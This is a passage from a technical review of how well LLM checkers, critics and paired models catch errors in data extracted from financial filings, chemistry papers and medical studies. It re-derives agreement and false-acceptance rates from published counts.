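Model strength explains part of this. The loop removed 41% of the errors with the best extractor and 21% with the weakest, and if that trend continued, a 7B model would gain little. But GPT-4 Turbo is from the same generation as those extractors and gained nothing from the ordinary critic. Nandula's small models did gain accuracy from retries when a program did the checking.

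The rules in the checker probably matter more. If assets don't equal liabilities plus equity, the failed sum is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement of its own answer. The critics and Molnár's checker had no such evidence. *FinVerify* (2026) directly compares a language-model judge with a system that uses filed data and recomputation where it can, on 357 financial answers, 190 of them wrong. The judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers and rejected 12 of the right ones. The other system rejected 65 right answers, but it made the right decision on 70.3% of the answers it ruled on, compared with 62.9% for the judge. Still, the sums that Kulkarni and Kulkarni name involve only about eight of their 25 fields, so sums alone are unlikely to account for a 41% reduction.

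Both checking loops allowed three retries, so the number of retries explains little. How much a retry can achieve seems to matter more. On the SEC filings, a single retry without a critique raised F1 by 0.021. On the S-1 filings, most companies' scores stayed the same even though the checker kept sending the lists back.

Some tasks were also easier to check than others. Total assets has a standard definition and appears in every annual report, so a checker has a clear target. The questions in TAT-QA and FinQA vary, and a phrase such as "other assets" can refer to two rows of the same table. A list of executives has no fixed length, and many of the missing names were on pages that the checker never received. Financial metrics were the easiest of the fields that Kulkarni and Kulkarni tested. The supervisor arrangement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.958 on them and 0.898 on executive pay. Kulkarni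 and Kulkarni don't give this breakdown for the checking loop, so its gain on financial figures alone could be larger or smaller than 0.040.

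## Chemistry papers: a second model audits extracted records

Most of the financial studies scored only a system's final output, which shows whether accuracy rose but not how often the checker was right. A study of chemistry papers gives better evidence about the checker, because people reviewed a sample of its verdicts. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) describes building a database on recycling PET, the polyester in packaging and textiles. One model extracted experiments from the literature, and another audited every record. The checker agreed with people on 85.7% of the records they reviewed. The published counts suggest that it would agree with them on about 95% of all the records in the test, but that it may have passed half or more of the wrong ones.

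### How the two models divide the work

Software first converts each paper to text, leaving out graphs and other images. It then splits the text into chunks of about ten sentences, keeping tables intact, and gives each chunk its own identifier.

The extractor, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the paper, a list of fields, detailed instructions and one worked example from another paper. For each experiment, it returns a record with eleven values: the catalyst, solvent, temperature, time and pressure; the masses of catalyst, PET and solvent; and the yield, conversion and selectivity. It also lists the identifiers of the chunks that support the record.

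The checker, GPT-OSS-120B, performs an open check, reading the whole paper alongside each record. It checks field by field whether the paper supports the value, and whether all the values belong to the same experiment. It then writes a short critique citing chunks of the paper, accepts or rejects the record, and proposes a corrected value, with evidence, for each field it marks as wrong.

The researchers tried all nine pairings of three models and chose this one because it combined a high F1 with a checker they could run without usage charges. Luna was the best extractor of the three, so the checker was weaker at extraction than the model it audited. All three models come from OpenAI, so the extractor and checker belong to one model family, although bin Javaid and colleagues call the checker independent.

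The result of a check can depend on which model does the checking. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), a project that extracts recipes for making materials, five models scored the same record, which a human expert had accepted. Their overall scores ranged from 3.2 to 4.9.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A chemistry paper may report a dozen runs that use the same catalyst and solvent and differ only in temperature, time or quantities. An extractor can combine the temperature of one run with the yield of the next. Both values appear in the paper, and the combined record looks plausible to a chemist. It usually stays within physical limits, such as yield not exceeding conversion.

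This happens in other fields too. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a paper with two experiments on one compound. One tracked the protein's breakdown over time and found that it peaked at 6 to 9 hours, while the other compared doses at 12 hours. The extractor assigned "6–9 h" to the dose experiment. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) uses the category "wrong pairing" for errors in which the extractor swaps values between two or more materials.

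In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) counted such errors in studies that report statistical associations. They tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on papers from five fields, where the models had to match each pair of variables with its method and result. Of 2,403 wrong outputs, 518 (21.6%) combined a real pair of variables with a method, effect size or condition from an unrelated analysis. Most of these came from papers that analysed the same variables several times.

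The share can be higher when labels are complicated. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, extracted measurements of how crystals bend light differently under a voltage. In one diagnostic run, nearly half of the values scored as wrong were the right number under the wrong label, such as the wrong direction in the crystal. Some of these errors also passed the system's checks. Of 112 values that had passed, drawn from three papers, 30 were defective, and 11 of those had the right number under the wrong direction label.

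### A baseline that needs an answer key

Bin Javaid and colleagues tested their checker on 24 papers about one type of PET recycling, for which they had a reference standard of 295 hand-collected experiments. The extractor returned 296 records from these papers. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with those of a baseline program that scores each record against the reference standard without reading the paper.

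Because several experiments can share a catalyst, the program first has to match each record to a reference experiment. It gives every possible pair of record and experiment a penalty, averaged over ten fields. For a number, the penalty grows from 0 for an exact match to 1 for a difference of 20% or more. The penalty is also 1 if a value is missing on one side, the solvents differ, or the catalyst names are less than 60% similar. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment, then chooses the pairs with the lowest total penalty. A record counts as right if the catalyst names are similar enough and the average penalty is below 0.30.

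This rule is strict about names and gaps but lenient about figures. Two of the ten fields can be completely wrong for a penalty of only 0.20. Suppose one run gave a yield of 60% at 180 °C and another gave 80% at 190 °C, with everything else equal. A record that combines 190 °C with the 60% yield matches the first run with a penalty of about 0.03. The baseline accepts this record, so it would miss the kind of mixing the checker is supposed to find.

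### What people found in 112 records

People compared 112 of the 296 records with the papers. They reviewed every record that the checker, the baseline or both flagged, but only a random sample of those that both accepted.

| Group | Records in the test | Reviewed by people | Checker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker and baseline both accepted | 233 | 49 | 49 |
| Checker and baseline disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
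| Checker and baseline both flagged | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 296 | 112 | 96 |

The paper gives the total of 96 and the first two counts in the last column. Subtracting those counts from the total leaves 4 for the 12 records that both flagged. People found nothing wrong in the other 8.

Disputed records make up 46% of the review but only 17% of the test, so 85.7% understates how often the checker agreed with people. If the checker was right about all 233 jointly accepted records, its total was 233 + 43 + 4 = 280 correct out of 296, or 94.6%. The review found no errors in 49 of the jointly accepted records, but even if 6% of the 233 were wrong, a random sample of 49 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. In that case, there would be about 14 undetected errors, and the agreement rate would be about 90%.

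The false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone, because it depends on how many of the 51 disagreements were records that the checker accepted and the baseline rejected. In 34 of them, the record had no counterpart in the reference standard, so the baseline could only reject it and the checker must have accepted it. In the other 17, either one could have accepted the record.

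The baseline's F1 offers a clue. If the checker accepted all 51 disputed records, the baseline accepted exactly 233 records, and F1 is 2 × 233 / (296 + 295) = 0.79. This is close to the average of 0.780 that bin Javaid and colleagues report for test runs in which the extractor cited its sources. The verdicts would then be:

| | Record right, according to people | Record wrong, according to people |
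|---|---|---|
| Checker accepted | 276 | 8 |
| Checker flagged | 8 | 4 |

On these numbers, the checker accepted 8 of the 12 wrong records, a false acceptance rate of 67%, and flagged 2.8% of the correct ones. Keeping only the accepted records would raise the share of correct records from 95.9% to 97.2%. Accepting every record would have matched the human verdicts slightly more often than the checker did.

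This reconstruction is uncertain because the published counts alone are consistent with any false acceptance rate from zero to 67%. If the checker rejected four or fewer of the disputed records, the rate was at least 50%. The estimate is also rough because there were so few wrong records, but it is similar to the 71% that Jin and colleagues found for medical images.

The paper puts more weight on the cases where the checker and the baseline disagreed. People sided with the checker in 43 of them and with the baseline in 8, a result very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷). But in at least 26 of those 43 cases, the baseline had to reject the record because the reference standard lacked it, and the checker was right because it left a good record alone. The checker therefore caught errors in at most 17 of the 43 cases, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's claim that the checker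 was much better at catching errors.

An incomplete reference standard can make an extractor look worse than it is. The baseline accepted between 79% and 84% of the records, but the human reviews suggest that at least 90% were right, if the unreviewed records were as good as the 49 in the sample.

### Corrections to single fields

The checker's proposed corrections were more reliable than its judgments of whole records. People reviewed 120 of the corrections and judged 59 (49%) to be real fixes, 57 (48%) to be no better or worse than the extractor's version, and 4 (3%) to be wrong. Some of the 57, for instance, used a different name for the same chemical.

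On this sample, applying every correction automatically would have fixed 59 fields and introduced errors into at most 4. In the financial experiments, Tan and colleagues' critic made about as many answers wrong as it fixed. One likely reason for the difference is that this checker has a narrower task. It compares a named field with the source and must give evidence for any change, whereas the critic comments on a whole chain of reasoning.

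The equally valid corrections may also explain the false alarms. If the checker rejects a record only because it prefers another name for the catalyst, people will judge the record correct. Telling the checker to reject records only for differences that change a figure or a chemical might therefore remove many false alarms. Its prompt already told it to ignore harmless differences in format, so the new instruction may also need examples.

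The 120 corrections may not all come from the test run described above. The checker flagged at most 29 records in that run, so they would have to average more than four corrections each.

### The full run and its typical error

The researchers then ran the system on 1,026 papers. Extraction cost $8.63, less than a cent per paper. After removing experiments with solid or unverified catalysts, they had 3,942 records from 561 papers, and the checker audited all of them.

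| Checker's verdict | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 2,661 | 67.5% |
| Rejected, with a proposed correction | 1,202 | 30.5% |
| Rejected outright | 79 | 2.0% |

The most common corrections were to catalyst mass (508) and solvent mass (327). According to bin Javaid and colleagues, authors often state absolute masses once, in the methods section, and then give only ratios in the results table. An extractor can read the ratios correctly and still calculate the wrong masses.

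For example, a paper's methods section might specify 5 g of PET for each run, while its results table lists a run with 2% catalyst by weight of PET and a 4:1 ratio of solvent to PET by weight. The correct masses are 0.10 g of catalyst and 20 g of solvent. If the extractor takes the PET mass from a 10 g scale-up test described elsewhere, it returns 0.20 g and 40 g, which are twice the correct masses even though the ratios are right.

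Searching the paper for the extracted number would not help, because even the correct 0.10 g may not appear in the text. The checker has to find the methods paragraph, decide that it applies to this run and repeat the calculation. The extractor was instructed to carry such shared conditions forward and compute the masses, but that did not prevent the problem. This is the researchers' explanation, and they did not count how many corrections had this cause.

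The checker flagged 32.5% of the records in the full run, compared with at most 10% in the test. Either the extractor made many more errors on the wider set of papers or the checker raised many more false alarms. If the checker's false rejection rate had stayed near 3%, well over a thousand of the 1,281 flagged records would be wrong.

Both explanations are plausible. The test covered only glycolysis, which breaks PET down with ethylene glycol or a similar solvent, and most of the test involved one class of catalyst. The full run also included reactions with water and methanol. The worked examples all came from glycolysis papers, and the researchers had no reference standard for the other reactions. The human verdicts from the test therefore can't show how many of the 3,942 records are wrong.

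### What a citation adds

Requiring the extractor to cite its chunks seems to have made it more accurate. Over three runs of each version on the 24 test papers, the extractor averaged an F1 of 0.716 without citations and 0.780 with them. If citations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.079), so the gain is promising but not established. The researchers suggest that having to cite a passage may focus the model's attention on it.

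The benefit to a human reviewer is clearer. In the software that bin Javaid and colleagues released, selecting a record highlights its cited chunks in the paper, so a reviewer can start with a few passages instead of the whole text. However, the extractor cites chunks for the record as a whole, so the reviewer still has to work out which chunk supports which value. In the example above, a sound record would cite both the table and the methods paragraph, so a missing citation to the methods paragraph would be a useful warning.

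The extractor gave 14,098 citations, and 96.5% of them pointed to a chunk that exists in the paper. Most of the others were identifiers the model had copied from the worked example in its prompt. Checking that the chunk exists can expose an invented citation, but it doesn't show that the cited passage supports the value.

*TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for neutron experiments in which software checks whether a quotation appears in the cited chunk, elsewhere in the source paper or nowhere. People then separately judge whether the quotation supports the extracted fact, and they have a specific label for a correct value with a faulty citation.

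A checker's citations can also be misleading. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), people extracted the data and a model reviewed it. The researchers deliberately swapped rows and columns in a table covering ten sources, misplacing 40 entries. The model marked the misplaced entries as correct and cited page numbers for them. It also confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. Most of the entries were not figures, but misplacing them is the same error as taking a yield from the neighbouring experiment.

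### Choosing which records people should read

bin Javaid and colleagues present the checker mainly as a way to direct human review. They published its corrections as a list of suggestions beside the original records and did not apply them automatically. Reviewing the 1,281 flagged records is much less work than reviewing all 3,942, and an operator with less time could start with the masses.

In the reconstruction above, people who read only the 12 flagged records would have found a third of the wrong records by reading 4% of the test set. That is about eight times as efficient as reading at random, but it leaves the other two-thirds in the database. The researchers advise reviewing only the records on which two automatic graders disagree, but this is hard to do at scale because their second grader needs a reference standard.

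A score can be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it lets people start with the most suspicious records. Manoj and colleagues ranked records by how far they departed from physical rules, other papers and a model's predictions. In an artificial dataset where 15% of the records were wrong, the most suspicious 15% contained 83% of the errors. They designed the dataset themselves, so the result shows what ranking can achieve under favourable conditions. They estimate that a person can check a record in seconds when the source passage is stored beside each value.

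People also need to read some records that the checker accepted. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain why in *HUGO-CS*, which covers cold spraying, a way to build up metal coatings by firing powder at high speed. Their system flags papers for human review when the extraction is malformed, contains unusual values or seems incomplete. Because these are the hardest cases, the error rate in flagged papers would overstate the error rate in the rest. They therefore drew 20 unflagged papers at random and extracted the 80 experiments in them by hand.

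The same approach would fill the main gap in the PET study. If people reviewed 300 randomly chosen records from the 2,661 that the checker accepted and found no errors, the error rate among accepted records would probably be below about 1%.

### Experiments that never reach the checker

The PET audit checks only the records that the extractor returned, so it cannot find an experiment that the extractor missed. Of the 296 records in the test, 259 had a counterpart among the 295 reference experiments. With one-to-one matching, this leaves 36 reference experiments, or 12%, without a record.

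Price and colleagues look for such gaps with a second prompt, in which they ask the model how many experiments the paper describes and what they measured, but not what the results were. If the model counts eight experiments and the extractor returned three, five are probably missing, and the paper moves up the list for manual extraction. Counting experiments is easier than filling in 144 fields for each one, so the count can be right even when the extraction is incomplete.

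This should work best when the omissions are concentrated in a few papers. In the protein-degradation study, 24 of the 29 missing records for one class of compounds came from a single paper, and 21 of those belonged to five compounds.

Results that appear only in graphs are harder to recover. The cold-spray extractor also worked from text alone, and Price and colleagues found that many of the experiments it missed were in figures. They could still tell that experiments were missing when the methods section described them, but people had to read the values off the graphs. The PET researchers removed graph-only experiments from the reference standard, so the 12% does not include them.

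## Medical evidence reviews: two models extract separately and their figures are compared

The checker in the PET project saw each record before judging it. Medical researchers often avoid this by having two people extract the same data separately and then compare their results. They do this for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question, and for meta-analyses, which pool the studies' numbers into one estimate. Researchers have since tried this with two language models. Answers that both models agree on are more likely to be right than answers from one model, but the gain is moderate. In one study, 6% of the agreed answers were wrong, and in another, up to 12% were wrong or incomplete.

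### How two people divide the work

One reviewer can extract the data and a second verify them, which is an open check. Alternatively, two reviewers can extract the data independently and settle their differences by discussion or with a third person. Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006) compared the two methods on 30 clinical trials in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, give the error rates as 17.7% with extraction and verification and 14.5% with independent extraction. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, and the pooled treatment effects hardly differed between the methods.

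The last two results come from *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review for which one person extracted the data and another verified them. Its text mislabels the gap between the two methods as a "risk difference" of 21.7%, which would mean 21.7 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points, and 21.7% is the relative difference, as the review's table correctly labels it.

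A larger trial, *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), found a smaller gap. In it, 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. They made errors in 16% of items when one person checked the other's work, and in 15% when both extracted independently. Independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer per article. The error rate was 17% with a third method, in which the first person used software to link each item to its place in the article before the second person checked it.

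Reconciling two extractions removed surprisingly few errors in that trial. E, Saldanha and colleagues report in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?* that, before the pairs compared their answers, experienced people made errors in 19% of items and less experienced people in 21%. If these errors had been independent, both people would have been wrong on only about 4% of items. Errors remained in 15% after reconciliation, which suggests that the pairs often made the same mistakes or settled their differences wrongly. For the articles' results, omissions (45%) were far more common than wrong values (5%), and comparing two extractions cannot reveal a result that both people missed.

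Zhu and colleagues' own trial, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, covered only figures. Graduate students extracted four counts from each of 20 clinical trials: the number of patients in each group and the number who had a given side effect or complication. They got at least one count wrong in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After pairs of students compared and discussed their answers, the rates were still 45% and 40%. Comparison has limited power when people are wrong this often. Two people who are each wrong on 65% of trials would both be wrong on 42% of them even if their errors were independent, though not necessarily in the same count.

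These human error rates are a poor benchmark for models. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) compare GPT-4o's 5.2% rate of false answers with the 17.7% and 14.5% from Buscemi and colleagues' trial in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*. But the human rates include omissions, while the 5.2% excludes missing or incomplete answers. The two studies also used papers from different fields. Jensen and colleagues attribute the 17.7% to a single reviewer, although a second person had already checked those data.

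### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on knee surgery

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same instructions and the same eight papers on children and adolescents who needed a second reconstruction of a knee ligament. Each model filled in 48 fields per paper, 384 in all, without access to the other's output. Two medical students and a surgical resident had built the reference standard, and the resident then graded every answer as right, partly right or wrong. Most partly right answers left out a detail, such as the range that goes with a mean.

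| | Gemini 3 Pro right | Gemini 3 Pro partly right | Gemini 3 Pro wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 right | 315 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 partly right | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 wrong | 9 | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5.2 was fully right in 328 fields (85.4%) and Gemini in 326 (84.9%). Comparing their answers would flag the 26 fields in which their grades differ, and in 24 of those one model had the full answer. Both models were fully right in 315 (88.0%) of the other 358 fields. The grades don't show whether two wrong answers matched. If the answers differed in all 15 fields that both models got wrong, the comparison would flag those too, and both models would be fully right in 91.8% of the remaining fields.

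The comparison looks weaker when only outright errors are counted. Suppose GPT-5.2 extracts the figures and Gemini checks them blind. GPT-5.2 gave 25 wrong answers, and Gemini was also wrong on 15 of those fields, so the false acceptance rate could be as high as 60%. If their errors were independent, both models would have been wrong on the same field only once or twice. The same difficult passages may have misled both models, and some of the 15 could be mistakes in the reference standard.

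The paper's main claim is that at least one model was fully right in 365 fields (95.1%), but its detailed counts add up to 339 (88.3%). Even the lower figure is an upper limit that comparing the models' answers can't reach on its own, because someone still has to find out which model is right when they disagree.

That work would be small here, since 26 fields are 7% of the total. Running both models cost $3.22, and the slower one took 36 minutes. The 43 fields in which both models were partly right or both were wrong are a more serious problem, because a person who reads only the disagreements may never see them.

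### What a filter accepts and what it leaves for people

An earlier study with the same design measured the accuracy of agreed answers directly. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two models from early 2024, to extract 23 variables from publications on prostate cancer trials. Numerical answers counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly. On the 17 test publications, the models agreed on 342 of 391 answers, and 94% of the agreed answers were right. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 41% of the 49 disputed answers and Claude 3 Opus on 50%.

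Across all the test answers, the two models were 89% and 90% accurate, so requiring agreement removed somewhat less than half of the errors. The agreed answers had a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%, which suggests that when both models were wrong, they had usually both missed a value that was in the paper. Human pairs in the 2019 trial had similar trouble with omissions.

The researchers then tried to settle the disputes without a person. They gave each model the source and the other model's answer and asked it to verify that answer. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed answers, and 76% of those were right. On the 24 still in dispute, GPT-4 Turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 45%.

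The rise from 41% or 50% to 76% overstates the benefit of the exchange, because the 76% covers only the disputes the models settled. Across all 49 disputes, Claude's accuracy rose from 50% to about 61%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 41% to about 48%. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from separating easier disputes from harder ones.

The table below shows what three rules would accept from the 391 test answers. Recall is calculated out of all 391. The counts are approximate because the study averaged its accuracy figures across publications.

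| What the system accepts | Accepted | Wrong among them | Precision | Recall | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer from Claude 3 Opus | 391 | 39 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Only answers on which both models agree | 342 | 21 | 94% | 82% | 49 |
| The same, plus answers agreed after the exchange | 367 | 27 | 93% | 87% | 24 |

Accepting only the answers on which the two models agree raises precision by four points and leaves 49 answers, or one in eight, for people to check. About half of these were errors by Claude, so a reviewer finds mistakes there five times as often as in a random sample. If the reviewer settles all 49 correctly, about 370 of the 391 answers are right, or 95%. The other 21 errors are in answers on which the models agreed, which the reviewer does not check.

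The exchange halves the reviewer's work but lets through about six more errors, or roughly one in four of the 25 newly agreed answers. Answers that match before either model has seen the other's are wrong 6% of the time. A system that uses such an exchange should record whether each answer matched before or after it, so that people can still read the later agreements when the figures matter. The exchange also added $2.06 to a cost of $3.40 per publication.

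### One model five times, or five models once

Running the same model again is simpler than setting up a second one. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested both approaches with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first had each model extract data five times from each of 18 papers on how strongly calcium binds to a heart protein. Of the extracted items, 76.4% were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% varied between runs.

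Running a model several times can expose errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur. On these papers, the seven models scored 89.0% on average in a single run. Taking the answer that a model gave in at least three of its five runs raised the average to 91.4%. Most of the improvement came from inconsistent models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which scored between 78.4% and 95.2% in its five runs, gained 6.5 points from the majority vote, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.2 points.

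Romanov and colleagues compared repeated runs with different models on a task that did not involve figures. The models answered yes or no on whether each of ten papers on brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, met each of 23 reporting criteria. The researchers scored the models on the 79.1% of the 230 judgments where two human reviewers agreed.

| Who votes | Agreement with the reviewers |
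|---|---|
| One model, five runs | 89.2% |
| Three different models, one run each | 92.1% |
| Five different models, one run each | 93.3% |

Running the same model repeatedly made little difference here, but running five different models once each raised agreement by 4.1 percentage points. That gain is only seven or eight judgments out of about 182, so its size is uncertain.

The result may not carry over exactly to figures. When two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. Two wrong figures can differ, so using different models could help more with figures.

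Disagreement between repeated runs was still a useful warning of error. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the reviewers' answer 93.2% of the time. This fell to 65.0% when one run differed and to 55.2% when two did. For a yes-or-no question, 55.2% is little better than chance, so an operator with only one model could send a person every question on which its runs disagreed. About one in fifteen of the unanimous answers would still be wrong on this task.

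Jensen and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice on 11 papers about preventing falls in older people, asking 22 questions about each. The two runs received the same grade for 98.2% of the items the papers reported, but for only 77.2% of the items they did not report. When a paper did not report an item, GPT-4o sometimes made up an answer instead of saying so. A second run can therefore help expose invented answers even when it comes from the same model.

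### Figures and the words that go with them

Several of these studies mix figures with text fields such as the country, the study design or the type of surgery. The evidence is mixed on whether two models agree less often on figures. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) found in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* that single models were less accurate on numeric fields than on text fields in two sets of trials on insomnia treatment. They concluded that their system could assist a human reviewer with text but could not yet replace people for numbers.

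Part of that gap comes from the grading. A number had to match the reference exactly, while two people judged whether a text answer had the same meaning. "Cognitive therapy for insomnia" can be a fair match for a longer description, but 48 is wrong if the reference has 49.

In the knee-surgery papers, the models extracted outcomes more accurately than details of the second operation, even though the outcome fields had the most figures. Both models were fully right in 85.7% of the 112 outcome fields, which include graft failures, return to sport and scores on knee questionnaires, and both were wrong in two. For details of the second operation, such as the type of graft and how the surgeon fixed it, both were fully right in only 68.8% of 64 fields and both were wrong in five. Vivekanantha and colleagues explain that the models often assigned a technique to the first operation when it belonged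 to the second.

GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in Jensen and colleagues' study. Its two runs received the same grade for 98.3% of general facts about the papers but for only 78.7% of outcome data. But more of the outcome data were missing from the papers, so the difference may have more to do with missing information than with numbers.

Romanov and colleagues most clearly separate accuracy on a figure from accuracy on its context. Across all seven models, the two binding constants were right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the models identified the corresponding protein preparation in only 80.7%. The scoring favours the constants, because the researchers used them to match each extracted row to a reference row. A model that gave the right constant for the wrong preparation could therefore be marked correct on the constant and wrong on the preparation.

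Comparing only the numbers that two models extract can miss disagreements about what those numbers refer to. Suppose both models return 12 infections from a trial, but one assigns them to the treatment group and the other to the control group. A program that compares only the values will accept the 12. A program that also compares the group, the time of measurement and the unit will flag the disagreement, but it needs a rule for harmless differences in wording. Otherwise, people will have to check many labels that mean the same thing.

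Evidence from human extractors suggests limiting second extraction to the figures that matter most. Mathes and colleagues quote the standards of Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews. These standards require two people to extract outcome data independently, but not the general characteristics of a study. In the knee-surgery test, both models got the authors, year, journal and design of every paper right, so a second extraction of those fields would have found no errors.

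### Agreement of 88.76% between two models

Two models' agreement rate can be measured without a reference standard, but it can differ from their accuracy. *From Papers to Property Tables* (Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a materials science study, reports both figures for data extracted from 30 papers on spall strength, the stress at which a metal tears apart from inside after a shock. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 94.69% of 11,967 values. Claude Opus 4.5, given the same instructions and papers, agreed with Gemini on 88.76% of values.

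Neither number determines how accurate the agreed values are, and Rameshbabu and colleagues do not report that accuracy. Gemini was wrong on 5.31% of all values. If Claude disagreed with it on every one of those, all the agreed values are right. If Claude made the same mistake each time, 94.0% of the agreed values are right, which is slightly worse than the 94.69% from accepting everything from Gemini. An agreement rate of 88.76% is compatible with both cases.

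Agreement and accuracy also diverge by the type of source:

| Where the value came from | Gemini 3 Pro right | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Text or table | 94.93% | 89.26% |
| Calculated from other values | 92.04% | 85.54% |
| Read from a graph | 83.49% | 47.75% |

For values read from graphs, the models agreed less than half the time, although Gemini was right on five out of six. Since two different values can't normally both be right, Claude could have been right on at most 64%. Sending every disagreement to people would mean they check more than half of the graph values, mostly because the second model was weaker at reading graphs. With a pair like this, it may be better to use the second model only for text and tables and have people check a sample of the graph readings.

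In some disagreements, neither model made an error. One paper's table lists an upper and a lower value for the speed of a metal's surface when the metal begins to deform permanently. Gemini returned the lower value and Claude the upper one, and Rameshbabu and colleagues considered both choices defensible. Their remedy is to state in the prompt which value to use by default, which would make two models agree more often without making either better at reading the paper. In other cases, one model calculated a value that the other left blank, or the two read different numbers from the same graph, such as 0.45 and 0.55 gigapascals for one spall strength. By sorting a sample of disagreements this way, an operator can tell whether to rewrite the instructions, ask for missing values again or send the graphs to a person.

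## A checker that answers from the source without seeing the first answer

The two models in the medical studies filled in the same form, so a program could compare their answers field by field. When a model writes prose instead, such as a summary of a company's results, a blind checker has no fields to fill in. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by turning each important number in the text into a question, which a checker answers from the documents alone. Its system, developed mainly at Alibaba, also uses the agreement between the checker's answer and the original number to train the model. A small model became much more faithful to its documents after this training, but none of the experiments shows that hiding the first answer caused the improvement.

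### Turning a number into a question

MARCH has three roles. The Solver answers a user's question from a set of documents. The Proposer reads the Solver's answer, without the documents, and writes a question for every critical number in it. The Checker answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's text or numbers. The system then tests whether the Checker's numbers match the Solver's.

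Withholding the first answer keeps a plausible number from influencing how the checker reads the source. Suppose an extractor returns a company's 2024 revenue, 4,537, as its revenue for 2025. A checker that sees this answer can find 4,537 in the revenue row and stop there. A checker that doesn't see it has to choose a column itself, and if it chooses the 2025 column, its number will differ from the extractor's.

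This only works if the question is precise, and the Proposer's prompt has two rules for that. The question must include enough context to make the number the only correct answer. In the prompt's example, the Solver has written that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025. "How many people will take the bar exam in 2025?" is a bad question because it leaves out Beijing. The answer must also be a number with no percent sign, range or abbreviation such as "10k", so any unit has to go into the question.

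For the imaginary company, "What was total revenue in 2025, in millions of dollars?" meets both rules. Without the year, 4,537 would be an equally good answer. Without the unit, an extractor that reported $4,812 thousand would appear to agree with a checker that read $4,812 million.

Because the Proposer never sees the documents, its questions can only use context that the Solver wrote down. If the Solver writes only "revenue was 4,812", the Proposer can't specify the year or unit. An operator who wants the same fields from every filing can avoid this problem by writing the questions in advance.

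The Checker must state its evidence before each answer and reply "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the number. In the prompt's example, the documents give the number of Beijing candidates for 2024, so the correct reply to a question about 2025 is "Cannot answer". This instruction addresses the wrong-period errors that were common in financial filings.

Blind answers can also be reused. *B-CARE* (2026), a method for finding texts whose stance a classifier has labelled wrongly, uses a checker that doesn't see the label, so one reading of a text can serve several classifiers. It needed one reading for each of 5,206 texts, compared with 6,544 readings in total for a checker that sees the labels and rereads a text only when the classifiers' labels differ. An operator comparing several extractors on the same filings could save work by reusing one set of blind answers.

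### One percentage through the three roles

Li and colleagues give a complete example. The Solver receives eight abstracts about an unusual form of parkinsonism on the island of Guadeloupe and has to describe its symptoms. It reports that 50% of patients have dysautonomia, a failure of automatic functions such as blood-pressure control. The Proposer asks, "What percentage of patients with Guadeloupe syndrome have dysautonomia?" The Checker finds the figure in the third abstract and answers 50, matching the Solver's answer.

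The third abstract, from *Atypical parkinsonism in Guadeloupe* (Lannuzel, Höglinger and colleagues, 2007), doesn't support that claim. Lannuzel and colleagues studied 160 patients and described two local forms of the disease, which were about equally common. The 50% rate of dysautonomia applies to patients with the form that resembles progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that affects balance and eye movements. The abstract gives no rate for the other form, in which patients have dementia. The Proposer's question leaves out the subgroup, just as the bad example leaves out Beijing. The Checker could have replied "Cannot answer", but like the Solver, it attributed the 50% to all patients with the syndrome.

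The other four numbers in the example also match and have similar problems. The 89% comes from *Predominant cortical dysfunction in Guadeloupean parkinsonism* (2008) and the 78% from a sleep study by De Cock, Lannuzel and colleagues (2007). Every question is about "patients with Guadeloupe syndrome".

| Number | Symptom in the question | Patients the number describes in the source |
|---|---|---|
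| 52% | Hallucinations, lower end of the range | Those with the dementia form |
| 59% | Hallucinations, upper end of the range | Those with the palsy-like form |
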